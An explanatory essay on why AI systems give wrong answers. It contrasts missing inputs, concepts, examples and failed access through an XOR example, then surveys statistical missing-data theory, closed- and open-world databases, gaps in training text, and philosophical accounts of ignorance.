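# Ignorance and missing data in AI systems

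## Four systems that give wrong answers for different reasons

When an AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks something, people describe the lack in different ways. Statisticians speak of missing data, meaning an unobserved value of a variable that the dataset does contain. Philosophers speak of ignorance, and disagree over what it is and whether a machine can have it. Engineers mostly say that the model "doesn't know". All three descriptions tend to blur the differences between a system that never received a fact, one that received it but can't use it, and one that uses it correctly until the question is reversed. Distinguishing these cases helps people predict how a system will behave, repair it, or deliberately keep some piece of knowledge out of it. A two-bit example can show the differences, given a few terms from machine learning.

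### How a machine learns a rule

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rule that turns an input into an output. In machine learning, a person collects examples, called training data, and a procedure searches for a rule that fits them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of sorting cat pictures from dog pictures. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the task is to find a good rule for turning those numbers into 0 (dog) or 1 (cat).

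The designer of such a map chooses its general form, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a cost function, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers in the training data. Fitting a straight line through points on a graph works the same way, with slope and height as the two parameters. The result of training is the model. Its form limits which rules it can express, just as no choice of slope and height can make a straight line bend. The set of all rules that a kind of model can express is its hypothesis class. A model might score perfectly on its training data by memorising them, so developers measure performance on separate test data.

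A language model is a program trained to predict text, which can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Its parameters hold what it learned in training. When someone uses the model, it also receives text called its context, such as a question and related documents. The context affects the model's answer but doesn't change its parameters. Developers can change the parameters by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

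### System A: the missing bit

Two bits, x1 and x2, are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The answer y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This rule is "exclusive or" (XOR).

| x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows come up equally often, so a system that gets three of them right scores 75%.

System A has a missing input, which is a value the answer depends on that the system does not receive when it answers. It receives x1 but never x2. If x1 is 0, y equals x2, and if x1 is 1, y is the opposite of x2, so in both cases y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A has four possible rules (always 0, always 1, copy x1, reverse x1), and each is right on exactly two of the four rows. Tossing a coin does no better. More records of x1 and y would only confirm that the two answers are equally likely, and the only fix is to record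 x2. In most real problems, part of the input usually gives at least a hint of the answer.

### System B: no way to say "both at once"

System B receives both bits, and its training data include all four rows. Its hypothesis class is small. B can only multiply each bit by a weight, add the results, and answer 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t. This is the perceptron, a design from 1958. To reproduce the XOR table, B would have to meet four conditions:

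- for (0,0), the sum 0 must not exceed t, so t is at least 0;
- for (0,1), w2 must exceed t;
- for (1,0), w1 must exceed t;
- for (1,1), w1 + w2 must not exceed t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 exceeds t and the last condition fails. No weights can therefore satisfy all the conditions. The result comes from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 critique of perceptrons. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates it and cautions that it applies only to networks with a single layer.

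B can get at most three of the four rows right. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at one half, it computes ordinary "or" and errs only on (1,1). Other weights can move the error to any other row. A standard fitting method may not reach even 75%. Freedman (2019), in *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem*, derived the linear formula with the smallest total squared error on the table. It outputs 0.5 on every row, so it cannot tell the rows apart. The formula 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1 gets three rows right after rounding, but its squared error is ten times as large.

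More examples cannot help B, which already has every example there is. A new column can. Let x3 be the product x1·x2, which equals 1 only when both bits are 1. Freedman's linear fit, run again with this column, returns

y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

and the formula is exact: 0, 1, 1, and then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The column adds no fact about the world, since anyone can compute it from the two bits B already had. B lacked a way of representing "both at once". That is a missing concept, a distinction the answer depends on that the system has no way of representing.

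Finding the right column was easy here because the rule was known. In general, as Freedman remarks, nobody knows beforehand which column to add. The usual solution is a hidden layer, a row of several perceptron-like units between input and output. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how such a layer maps the bits to new features from which a simple threshold can produce the right answer. One unit can compute "or", another "and", and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Training can find the useful features, so the designer doesn't have to specify them.

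### System C: the row that never came up

System C has a hidden layer and can express any of the sixteen possible tables for two bits. Its training data contain the first three rows, thousands of times each, and never (1,1). Any rule on two bits has the form

y = a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2.

The three rows in the data force a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. They don't constrain d, because x1·x2 is 0 in all three. With the other values fixed, d alone determines the fourth row. XOR has d = −2 and "or" has d = −1, and both fit the training data perfectly. If C ends up with "or", it scores 75%.

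There is evidence that C will usually get the last row wrong. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, proved that several simplified networks learn to handle unseen inputs with the rule that depends least on products of many inputs. Their experiments suggest that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do the same. For C this rule means d = 0, which gives 2 on the last row, and 2 rounds to 1. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained transformers on XOR (the parity of two bits) with one combination withheld. Over five runs, the networks scored 100% on the combinations in the training data and 0% on the withheld one.

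Methods that judge a new case by its similarity to old ones have the same problem for a more obvious reason. The rows closest to (1,1) are (0,1) and (1,0), and both have the answer 1. Gray (2026) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* that a family of such methods fails on a withheld XOR entry.

Adding one example, (1,1) with answer 0, repairs this directly because it fixes d at −2. Ma and colleagues instead built into the network a pattern governing which inputs it combines, and accuracy on the withheld combination rose from 0% to 100% with no new data. But they drew the pattern by hand, knowing the rule, so they supplied the missing information themselves.

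Gray's experiment also shows that a network can sometimes work out a case absent from its training data. He trained small transformers on a row of cells in which each cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, and he masked one of the eight input patterns. A wrong value for the masked pattern causes errors in later steps, some of which are visible. Using an exact solver, he checked that one step of evidence does not determine the hidden outputs but two steps do. Some networks recovered the hidden entry, though only in 8 of 80 runs with short training. The term "missing example" should therefore cover only a case that the system never met in training and cannot work out from the cases it did meet. C's fourth row qualifies because the first three rows give no information about it.

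### Same score, different repair

If B and C have both learned "or", they give the same answers on all four rows, including the same wrong answer on (1,1). Testing can't distinguish them, but retraining can. If a developer adds the fourth row to C's data, C will get all four rows right. B already had that row, and if the developer repeats it until it dominates the cost function, B will get it right but fail on another row.

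Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, turns this into a general test by adding the correctly labelled case to the training data and retraining. If the new model handles all the data, Meek calls the original mistake a boundary error, as in C. If no rule available to the learner fits the enlarged data, he calls it a representation error, and one of his examples is a linear classifier facing XOR. He also counts "feature blindness", where the learner has no access to a feature that would distinguish two cases, as a representation error. This puts A and B in the same category, even though one needs a measurement and the other a concept.

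The two repairs also interact. If B gets the product column but loses the fourth row of its data, that column contains only zeros, so its weight could be anything and B is now the same as C. A richer hypothesis class supplies the missing concept but needs more examples to determine the rule.

### System D: the question turned round

System D is a language model that has learned the table under an invented name, from sentences of the form "the blick of 0 and 1 is 1". The name is invented because language models are trained on a great deal of text about XOR. D answers correctly when given any pair, but fails when a user asks which pairs have a blick of 1.

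Real models show a similar failure. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people. Thirty facts put the name before the description and thirty put the description first, each with thirty paraphrases. After training on the description-first facts, the largest version gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For name-first facts, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Yet models can easily reverse a fact that appears in their context.

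Newer models do much better. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Wikipedia facts that they could reproduce in their original setting. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones, and the gap shrank to two points when it reasoned before answering. The comparison with 2023 is loose, since a Wikipedia fact may well appear elsewhere in training in the opposite order. Reversal can also succeed with functions. The models in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) learned simple ones such as x + 14 from input-output pairs and could then find the input from the output, probably because they had seen functions inverted in earlier training. D is realistic for a model that has stored four arbitrary sentences, but less so for one that has connected them to a familiar rule.

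D may not "hold" the answer at all. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models could reverse a fact only if training had at some point required them to predict the first-named item from the second. Without that, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. The models appeared to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. On this reading, D never learned the reverse entries, so it fails for the same reason as C.

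Still, a user can get the complete answer to the reversed question from D by asking about the four pairs one at a time and noting which ones give 1, without using any outside fact. No series of questions will get the fourth row out of C. D's case deserves its own name, failed access, because the system holds the information but does not use it when the question comes in a certain form. Asking the question differently can fix this, and so can more varied training. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports far better results on reversal tasks from training on text in both word orders while keeping names intact.

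A and C are short of information, while B and D have the values they need but fall short in competence, the ability to use information to reach an answer.

### The textbook division of error

Learning theory has its own way of dividing up a model's error. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, following a 2008 paper by Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, compare four rules. Let E1 be the error rate of the best rule of any kind that uses the available inputs, E2 that of the best rule in the hypothesis class, E3 that of the rule in the class that fits the training data best, and E4 that of the rule that training actually returned. Then

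E4 = E1 + (E2 − E1) + (E3 − E2) + (E4 − E3).

The four terms are, in order, the irreducible error (or Bayes risk), the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) organise their review, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, around the same quantities but call the third "statistical error".

| System | Cause | Score | Repair | Nearest textbook term |
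|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | missing input | 50% | record the second bit | irreducible error |
| B | missing concept | at most 75% | a column for "both at once", or a hidden layer | approximation error |
| C | missing example | 75% | one example of (1,1) | estimation error |
| D | failed access | 100%, but fails in reverse | another form of question, or more varied training | none |

The match is closest for B, whose approximation error of 25 points depends only on the hypothesis class, not on the number of examples. For A, the word "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because the 50% error is irreducible only with the current inputs. Recording x2 would reduce it to zero.

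C fits the classical scheme badly. Estimation error normally shrinks as data accumulate, because the theory assumes that training and test cases come from the same source. C's source never produces (1,1), so more rows from it would not help. Also, "or" and XOR tie for the best fit to C's data, so the size of the third term depends on which one counts as the best. Abbe and colleagues therefore put this kind of gap outside the scheme, and the remaining question is which of the fitting rules the training procedure picks.

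None of the four systems is an example of optimisation error. It would appear in a network that had all four rows and enough hidden units if training stopped too early.

The scheme has no place for D, because all four terms are zero on the task it learned. If reversed questions are added to the test, D's failure counts as estimation error, like C's. Meek's scheme, which he proved to be exhaustive, likewise classes the mistake as a boundary error, because training on the reversed questions would fix it. Both schemes treat the reversed question as another unseen case, and neither records that D could already supply every row of the table.

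## What missing data means in statistics and machine learning

In statistics, whether System A in the two-bit example has missing data depends on which columns its table has. A has missing data if the table includes a blank column for x2, but the table is complete if its only columns are x1 and y. Most people would say that A has missing data in both cases, because it never receives its second bit.

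### Holes in a grid

A dataset can be laid out as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each variable. The textbook chapter *Missing data* describes missing values as "holes" in this grid and assumes that each hole hides a meaningful value that nobody recorded. That assumption fails for some blanks. If a patient dies before a trial measures quality of life, the score is undefined, and van Buuren points out in *Concepts in incomplete data* that estimating it makes little sense.

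Let Y be the whole grid, including the unobserved values, and split it into an observed part, Y_obs, and a missing part, Y_mis. A second grid of the same shape, R, has a 1 where the value in Y is observed and a 0 where it is missing. If the columns are age and income, a 34-year-old whose income is unrecorded has the row (34, ?) in Y and (1, 0) in R.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that produces the zeros. His answer treats R as random, with probabilities that may depend on Y. Let ψ stand for the parameters of that process. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, illustrates with a weighing scale:

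- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** Pr(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = Pr(R | ψ). The chance of a gap does not depend on the data at all. The scale's batteries run out.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** Pr(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = Pr(R | Y_obs, ψ). The chance of a gap may depend on recorded values but, given those, not on the hidden ones. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and somebody noted the surface each time.
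- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the expression does not simplify, so the chance of a gap depends on hidden values even after allowing for the recorded ones. The scale fails more often under heavy objects.

The term "missing at random" misleads many readers, because the data it describes can have very systematic gaps. Enders (2022), in *Introduction to Missing Data*, often prefers "conditionally missing at random", a term from the methodologist John Graham.

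### What "ignorable" means

An analyst usually cares about the parameters of the data, such as a recovery rate. Call these θ. The parameters ψ are a nuisance. The probability of everything the analyst has, Y_obs and R together, comes from adding up over all the values that the hidden cells might have:

f(Y_obs, R | θ, ψ) = Σ f(Y_obs, Y_mis | θ) · Pr(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ)

Under MAR the last factor is the same for every possible Y_mis, so it moves outside the sum:

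f(Y_obs, R | θ, ψ) = Pr(R | Y_obs, ψ) · f(Y_obs | θ)

Suppose also that θ and ψ are distinct, meaning that the value of one does not restrict the other. The first factor then multiplies the probability by the same amount for every θ, so the analyst can find the best-fitting θ from the second factor alone. Statisticians call the missingness "ignorable" when both conditions hold.

"Ignorable" describes the process behind the gaps, not anyone's ignorance. It means that an analyst can estimate θ without modelling that process. The hidden values remain unknown, and the term doesn't justify discarding the incomplete rows. Van Buuren warns that the analysis must still include all recorded factors that influence the gaps, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, worry that practitioners read the term as a broad licence to ignore the fact that data are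 missing.

Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians had been using "missing at random" for two different conditions. Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while many later authors required it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over a dataset with no gaps, in which large or small values could have gone missing but happened not to. Heitjan called the data MAR and Diggle denied it, and each was right by his own definition. Rubin's weaker condition is enough for comparing how well different values of θ fit, but confidence intervals need the stronger one because they refer to datasets that might have arisen.

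### A drug that does nothing

artint.info's *Missing Data*, part of an online AI textbook, has an example of a useless treatment that looks effective because the sickest patients leave the study. Here it is with numbers. A trial gives the drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Each group has 50 mild cases, of whom 80% recover, and 50 severe cases, of whom 20% recover. The drug makes severe patients feel worse, so 40 of them drop out, against 10 on the placebo. Assume that the dropouts recover at the same 20% rate as the severe patients who stay, but that the investigators never learn their outcomes.

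| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients who stayed and recovered | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Severe patients who stayed and recovered | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All who stayed and recovered | 42 of 60 (70%) | 48 of 90 (53%) |
| True recovery, dropouts included | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

If the investigators recorded severity at the start, they can correct the error. In both groups, 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe patients recovered. Since half of each original group was severe, the overall rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% for both. The recovery rates in this sum come from the patients who stayed, while the shares of mild and severe cases come from everyone who enrolled. The data are MAR because, among patients with the same treatment and severity, leaving is unrelated to recovery.

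The correction makes the estimate less precise. The recovery rate for severe patients on the drug is based on ten people, and if one more of them had recovered, the estimate for the whole drug group would have been 55%.

Deleting the severity column doesn't change how the patients behave, but their outcomes are no longer missing at random. Among drug patients, 8 of the 50 who recover have dropped out (16%), compared with 32 of the 50 who don't (64%). The chance of a gap now depends on the hidden outcome, and no recorded variable explains the difference. Enders calls this "MNAR by omission". Whether data are missing at random therefore depends on which columns the analyst has, as well as on why patients dropped out.

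Without severity, the remaining data are not enough to tell whether the drug works. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 dropouts on the drug might have recovered, so its true recovery rate could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. For the placebo the range is 48% to 58%, so the drug could be anywhere from 16 points worse to 34 points better. A trial a hundred times larger with the same pattern of dropout would give the same range. *Missing Data*, from the newer edition of the textbook on artint.info, adds that expectation maximisation, a standard algorithm for hidden values, will still converge on an answer in such a case, and calls what it learns "fiction".

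Comparing cases with and without a missing value can rule out MCAR, but it cannot separate MAR from MNAR, because those two differ in whether missingness depends on the missing values themselves. Enders simulated 275 pain patients with two scores, one for depression and one for how much control they felt over their pain, and then deleted half of the depression scores in different ways. When patients who felt little control were more likely to be missing a depression score (MAR), the average control score was 23.27 for patients with a depression score and 17.19 for those without. When more depressed patients were more likely to be missing one (MNAR), the averages were 21.47 and 19.13. Both differences are statistically significant and in the same direction. Enders concludes that analysts take ignorability "on faith".

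Researchers can make their assumptions about missing data more reasonable by recording more variables. In van Buuren's example, heavier children refuse to step on the scale but don't mind having their waists measured. Researchers can also suppose that the hidden values differ from the observed ones by some amount, vary that amount, and see when the conclusion changes. Van Buuren's *Ignorable or nonignorable?* reports simulations by Collins, Schafer and Kam in which omitting a relevant variable had a negligible effect if no more than a quarter of the values were missing and the omitted variable had a correlation of 0.4 with the variable of interest. In the drug group above, however, 40% of the outcomes are missing.

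### Filling in the holes

Imputation means replacing missing values with estimated ones so that an analyst can use the whole grid. For the children's weights, a simple version takes the distribution of the boys' known weights and draws a random value from it for each boy whose weight is missing, then does the same for the girls. Drawing at random, instead of entering the average each time, keeps the natural spread of weights. In multiple imputation, the analyst repeats the draws to produce several completed grids, and the differences between them indicate how much uncertainty the gaps add.

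Imputation adds no information of its own. If the drug trial recorded severity, imputation gives each severe dropout a 20% chance of recovery. That adds about 8 recoveries to the drug group's 42 and about 2 to the placebo group's 48, which brings both to 50. Without severity, each dropout on the drug gets the 70% rate of those who stayed, so about 28 of the 40 are counted as recovered. The drug group's total is then 70 out of 100, the same wrong rate as before imputation.

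Machine learning researchers have built many imputation methods. They usually compare these methods by taking a complete table, deleting some values under a chosen mechanism, and measuring how well each method restores them, as *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) tested 73 algorithms on 24 datasets and also used datasets with naturally occurring gaps. For those, identifying the best method required assuming that values were missing at random (MAR), because the true values are unknown.

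### A known variable with an unknown value

Suppose nobody running the drug trial thought of severity. The outcome column has 50 blanks, one for each dropout, but there are no blanks for severity because the table has no column for it. If the published table covers only the 150 patients who finished, it has no blanks.

In statistics, missing data are unknown values of a known variable. Investigators who thought of severity but couldn't measure it can add an empty column for it and treat it as a latent variable, one without any observed values. They can then look for substitute measurements or ask how strong its effect would have to be to change their conclusions. Investigators who never thought of severity, a condition theorists call unawareness, can't do any of this.

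The statistical idea of missing data can be read much more broadly than this. Van Buuren quotes the statistician Roderick Little, who wrote that statistics is "basically a missing data problem". On this view, people outside a survey's sample are rows with nothing filled in, and the result a patient would have had on the other treatment is a hidden value. Even System C's gap fits if someone writes out all four rows and leaves the last answer blank. But Little's advice begins with drawing a picture of what is missing, and a person can only draw a row or column they already know about, so the broader view covers only the gaps that somebody can name.

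A column can also have missing values that aren't marked as missing. Van Buuren's example is a questionnaire that lists diseases and asks people to tick the ones they have. A tick means yes, but an empty box may mean either that the person doesn't have the disease or that they skipped the question, and the data don't show which. The standard theory excludes this case by assuming that R is fully known. The statistician David Hand's list of fifteen kinds of "dark data", which Meng (2019) reproduces, begins with separate entries for "Data We Know Are Missing" and "Data We Don't Know Are Missing".

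### When a fact is not on the list

Many databases record only true statements, so anything they leave out could be either false or unknown. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) named the two ways of interpreting a missing statement. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that is neither in the database nor derivable from it is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown.

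One of Reiter's examples has four teachers (a, b, c, d), three students (A, B, C) and four recorded facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. On the closed reading, c and d do not teach B, but on the open reading either might do so without a record of it. To answer such questions on the open reading, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well, and in a real database these vastly outnumber the positive ones. The closed reading requires, in Reiter's words, that there be "no gaps in our knowledge", so it works well for an airline's timetable, where a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist.

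The closed reading can produce contradictions. Suppose a school records that either Ann or Bob teaches chemistry, without recording which. The database doesn't imply that Ann does or that Bob does, so the closed reading treats both claims as false. Together, these conclusions contradict the school's record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases, those whose rules never state an "either, or" of this kind.

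Large collections of general knowledge drawn from the web have gaps, and both readings work badly for them. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample entry on Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship but omits her French and Russian citizenships. A closed-world system correctly answers "no" when asked whether she was Australian, but it also answers "no" when asked whether she was French. An open-world system answers "unknown" to both questions, and it can answer "no" only if someone has entered negative facts. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an open-world system has to allow that Bob Dylan may have written the anthem of Vanuatu.

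Razniewski and colleagues note that such a collection may also lack a scientist altogether, with no sign that anyone is missing. Their survey describes ways to detect these gaps. If a text says that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the collection lists 217, then one is missing, even though nobody yet knows who. Curators can also record that a particular list is complete, so that readers can safely assume that anything absent from it doesn't belong there, while still treating absences elsewhere as unknown.

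Ordinary classifiers make a closed-world assumption about categories, treating every case as a member of a known class. A program trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will put a horse into one of the two groups. Terziyan and Nikulin (2019), in *Ignorance-Aware Approaches and Algorithms for Prototype Selection in Machine Learning*, propose setting aside regions where a new case may belong to no known class. They find these regions by looking for the largest empty spaces between training examples of different classes. This method can reveal missing examples but not missing columns. If a table of patients has no column for severity, a mild case and a severe case that are otherwise alike occupy the same point, with no empty space between them.

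### Text that was never there

A language model's training text is a long sequence of words, with no columns and no list of expected facts. Every position holds a word, so the grid R for this text would contain only 1s. A document that nobody wrote, or that a developer removed, leaves no empty position. The model will still reply to a question about the absent topic, much as System C produces an answer for the row it never encountered.

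*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that dialects and cultural references absent from training text will also be missing from what models write, and that the omissions may become permanent as developers train new models on AI-generated text. The paper warns of a likely trend but does not measure it. Measuring it would require a list of what the text should include.

People find gaps in training text by checking it against an outside list of what it might contain. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) used test questions as the list and checked whether their word sequences occurred in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Many sequences of four or more words did not. The measure is crude because the collection may express the same fact in other words. On a set of trivia questions, adding counts of word sequences in the collection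 to the model's own word probabilities improved the accuracy of detecting wrong answers by only one or two percentage points.

Language models are also poor at noticing when passages have been removed from a document in their context, as *AbsenceBench* (2025) found. In a transformer, each position draws on other positions, and a removed passage leaves no position to draw on. When the experimenters inserted a visible placeholder at each gap, the models recovered much of the lost performance.

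The placeholder only helps people who already know where the gap is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this problem in language models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors. When a panel re-examined suspected errors, it confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A checker can quote a wrong dose from the note, but it can't quote an omission. In the same study, the best instructions found by an automated search told the checking model to list items and check for each one. An omitted item then shows up as unmatched, provided it is on the list.

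## What ignorance is and whether a machine can have it

Missing data are gaps in a dataset, whereas ignorance requires someone who doesn't know something. If a patient's income is missing from a table, the table is incomplete, and the doctor reading it doesn't know the income. A language model with a gap in its training might be like the table or like the doctor, depending partly on what ignorance is. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, took up that question late. Peels and Blaauw observe in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance* that none of the field's major handbooks has a chapter on ignorance.

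### Three definitions

Most philosophers who mention ignorance assume that it is lack of knowledge, and rarely defend the assumption. Piedrahita rejects this definition in *Lucky Ignorance, Modality and Lack of Knowledge* but states it precisely: for any subject S and proposition p, S is ignorant that p if and only if S lacks knowledge that p. Pierre Le Morvan, who defends the definition, calls it the Standard View. Knowledge has several requirements, so on this view a person can be ignorant of a truth in several ways. She may have no belief about it, believe the opposite, believe it without justification, or believe it with justification but be right only by luck.

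Rik Peels defends the New View, on which ignorance is lack of true belief. On this view, someone who believes a truth is not ignorant of it, even if her belief is unjustified. Peels and Blaauw note that there are possible positions between this and the view that ignorance is lack of knowledge. For example, ignorance could be lack of justified true belief.

In *Ignorance and Inquiry* (2021), Duncan Pritchard argues that ignorance involves "an intellectual failing of inquiry" as well as a lack of knowledge or true belief. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Peels's 2023 book calls this the Normative View, on which ignorance is an absence of knowledge or true belief that comes from violating an epistemic obligation, meaning a duty about how to find things out.

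Three cases show the differences: a person who believes, correctly but by luck, that it is 3 p.m.; a person who rightly rejects the claim that 1 + 1 = 3; and a stone lying in a field.

| | Lucky true belief | Falsehood rightly rejected | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard View | ignorant | ignorant, if the definition has no restriction to truths | ignorant, if anything can be a subject |
| New View | not ignorant | not ignorant, because only truths count | ignorant, if anything can be a subject |
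| Normative View | not ignorant, if the person inquired properly | not ignorant | not ignorant |

### Right by luck

In *Ignorance Is Lack of True Belief* (2011), Peels gives an example of a lucky belief. He imagines walking into his living room at 3 p.m. and reading the time off a clock that has always worked but stopped 24 hours earlier. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most epistemologists would deny that he knows the time. Peels finds it implausible to say he is ignorant of it.

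Le Morvan replies that Peels conflates ignorance of a proposition with ignorance of a fact. The man in the living room understands the proposition that it is 3 p.m., so he is not ignorant of it, but he is still ignorant of the fact. Peels doubts that anyone can be ignorant of a proposition apart from being ignorant of its truth. Until the day he wrote his paper, he had never considered whether ducks are smaller than leopards, and he can't see what he was ignorant of before then. He admits that if his opponents still disagree, their intuitions about the word simply differ from his.

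He therefore adds an argument from excuses. The director of a demolition company knocks down an old barn that is a historical monument. If she blamelessly believed it was an ordinary barn, she has an excuse. If she suspended judgement and went ahead because it probably wasn't a monument, she has a partial excuse. If she had a true belief that it was a monument but did not know it, she has no excuse. Peels holds that blameless ignorance always excuses at least in part, so he concludes that her true belief cannot have been ignorance. A defender of the Standard View could answer that the excuse comes from lacking the belief, so ignorance that leaves the belief in place does not excuse. The argument works only for people who already accept that every kind of blameless ignorance excuses.

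Piedrahita separates two kinds of luck. A shepherd sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a real sheep is hidden behind the dog. A tourist driving through a county full of fake barn fronts happens to stop at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. On the usual view, neither of them knows, because each could so easily have been wrong. But the tourist's seeing the barn explains why her belief is true, while the shepherd's eyesight explains only why he has his belief, not why it is true. Piedrahita says that the tourist has "epistemic access" to the fact and is not ignorant of it. The man with the stopped clock is more like the shepherd.

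The Normative View divides the lucky cases differently again, by how well the person inquired. Glancing at a clock that has always worked is a good way to find out the time, so someone who gets the right time from it by luck plausibly isn't ignorant. Peels also describes a truck driver in Miami who believes, against all the evidence, that he will be the next president, and so believes that the next president lives in Miami. His belief about the city is true because the actual next president, a woman he has never heard of, lives there. He isn't ignorant of where the next president lives on the New View, but he plausibly is on the Normative View, because he lacks knowledge and inquired very badly.

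### What a person can be ignorant of

Taken literally, the Standard View makes everyone ignorant that 1 + 1 = 3, including people who have done the sum, because nobody can know something false. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) lists several authors who refuse to call this ignorance, including Peels and Pritchard. The New View has the same problem if "lack of true belief" applies to any proposition. Peels avoids it by holding that people can be ignorant only of truths. For example, if Sam wrongly believes that a Canadian robbed him, he is ignorant that the robber was not a Canadian.

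Logicians have two ways of fixing the Standard View. They can say that S is ignorant that p only when p is true and S doesn't know it, or that S is ignorant *whether* p when S knows neither that p is true nor that it is false. Under either definition, someone who has worked out a sum doesn't count as ignorant for failing to know a wrong answer.

Peels distinguishes six ways of being ignorant of a truth. The examples below all concern the truth that the old barn is a historical monument.

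| Form | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving | believes the opposite | The director takes it for an ordinary barn. |
| Suspending | has considered the matter and withholds judgement | She has two expert reports that disagree. |
| Undecided | has begun to consider it but reached no view | A phone call interrupts her while she is looking into it. |
| Unconsidered | has never considered it but would believe it at once | The law protects all barns built before 1700 and her files give this one's date, but she has never put the two together. |
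| Deep | has never considered it and would need more evidence | The question never crossed her mind, and only the county register could settle it. |
| Complete | cannot consider it, for want of concepts or abilities | Her two-year-old son has seen the barn but has no idea of a historical monument. |

Complete ignorance in a person corresponds to a missing concept in a machine. Peels's example is Confucius, who had no attitude towards the proposition that Spain won the 2010 World Cup because he had no concept of Spain or the World Cup.

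The line between unconsidered ignorance and ordinary belief is hard to draw. Almost nobody has considered whether they are less than fifty feet tall, but Peels thinks nearly everyone believes they are. He contrasts this with the case of the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that every property picks out a set of things that have it. Bertrand Russell showed that the property of not being a member of itself is an exception. Frege would surely have seen this if he had considered it, but he didn't believe it beforehand, since he held the principle it refutes. So being ready to believe something on reflection doesn't always amount to already believing it.

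The Notre Dame reviewer suggests a form of ignorance missing from Peels's list, "ignoring ignorance", in which someone has the concepts and the evidence but wouldn't form the true belief even if made to consider the question. Peels could file each such case under one of his six headings, but that would hide what the cases have in common. A model shows the same pattern when it has the relevant information in its context and still answers wrongly.

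All six forms concern facts. Peels also recognises ignorance of objects, which is lack of acquaintance, and practical ignorance, which is not knowing how to do something. Someone who has read every guidebook to Lisbon but never been there may still be ignorant of the city, and someone who can explain how a bicycle stays upright may be unable to ride one. In Peels and Blaauw's volume, Nikolaj Nottelmann argues that at least some practical ignorance differs in important respects from ignorance of facts. System B, the single-layer classifier in the two-bit example, had every row of its table but could not compute the answer, so its problem looks practical.

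### The stone, the mole and the blind man

The table above has the stone as ignorant on two of the definitions unless something limits who can be a subject. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2020), in *What Ignorance Could Not Be*, argue that the Standard View and the New View both give conditions that are necessary for ignorance without being sufficient. Many philosophers would add that ignorance belongs only to beings that can know. This gives an argument that AI systems are never ignorant:

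1. Only something that could know can be ignorant.
2. AI systems cannot know or believe anything.
3. So AI systems cannot be ignorant.

The claim that only a possible knower can be ignorant draws on Aristotle's distinction between absence and privation, which is the lack of something that a thing ought by nature to have. A person without sight is blind, but a stone isn't, because it isn't in a stone's nature to see. If ignorance is a privation of knowledge, a stone can't be ignorant either.

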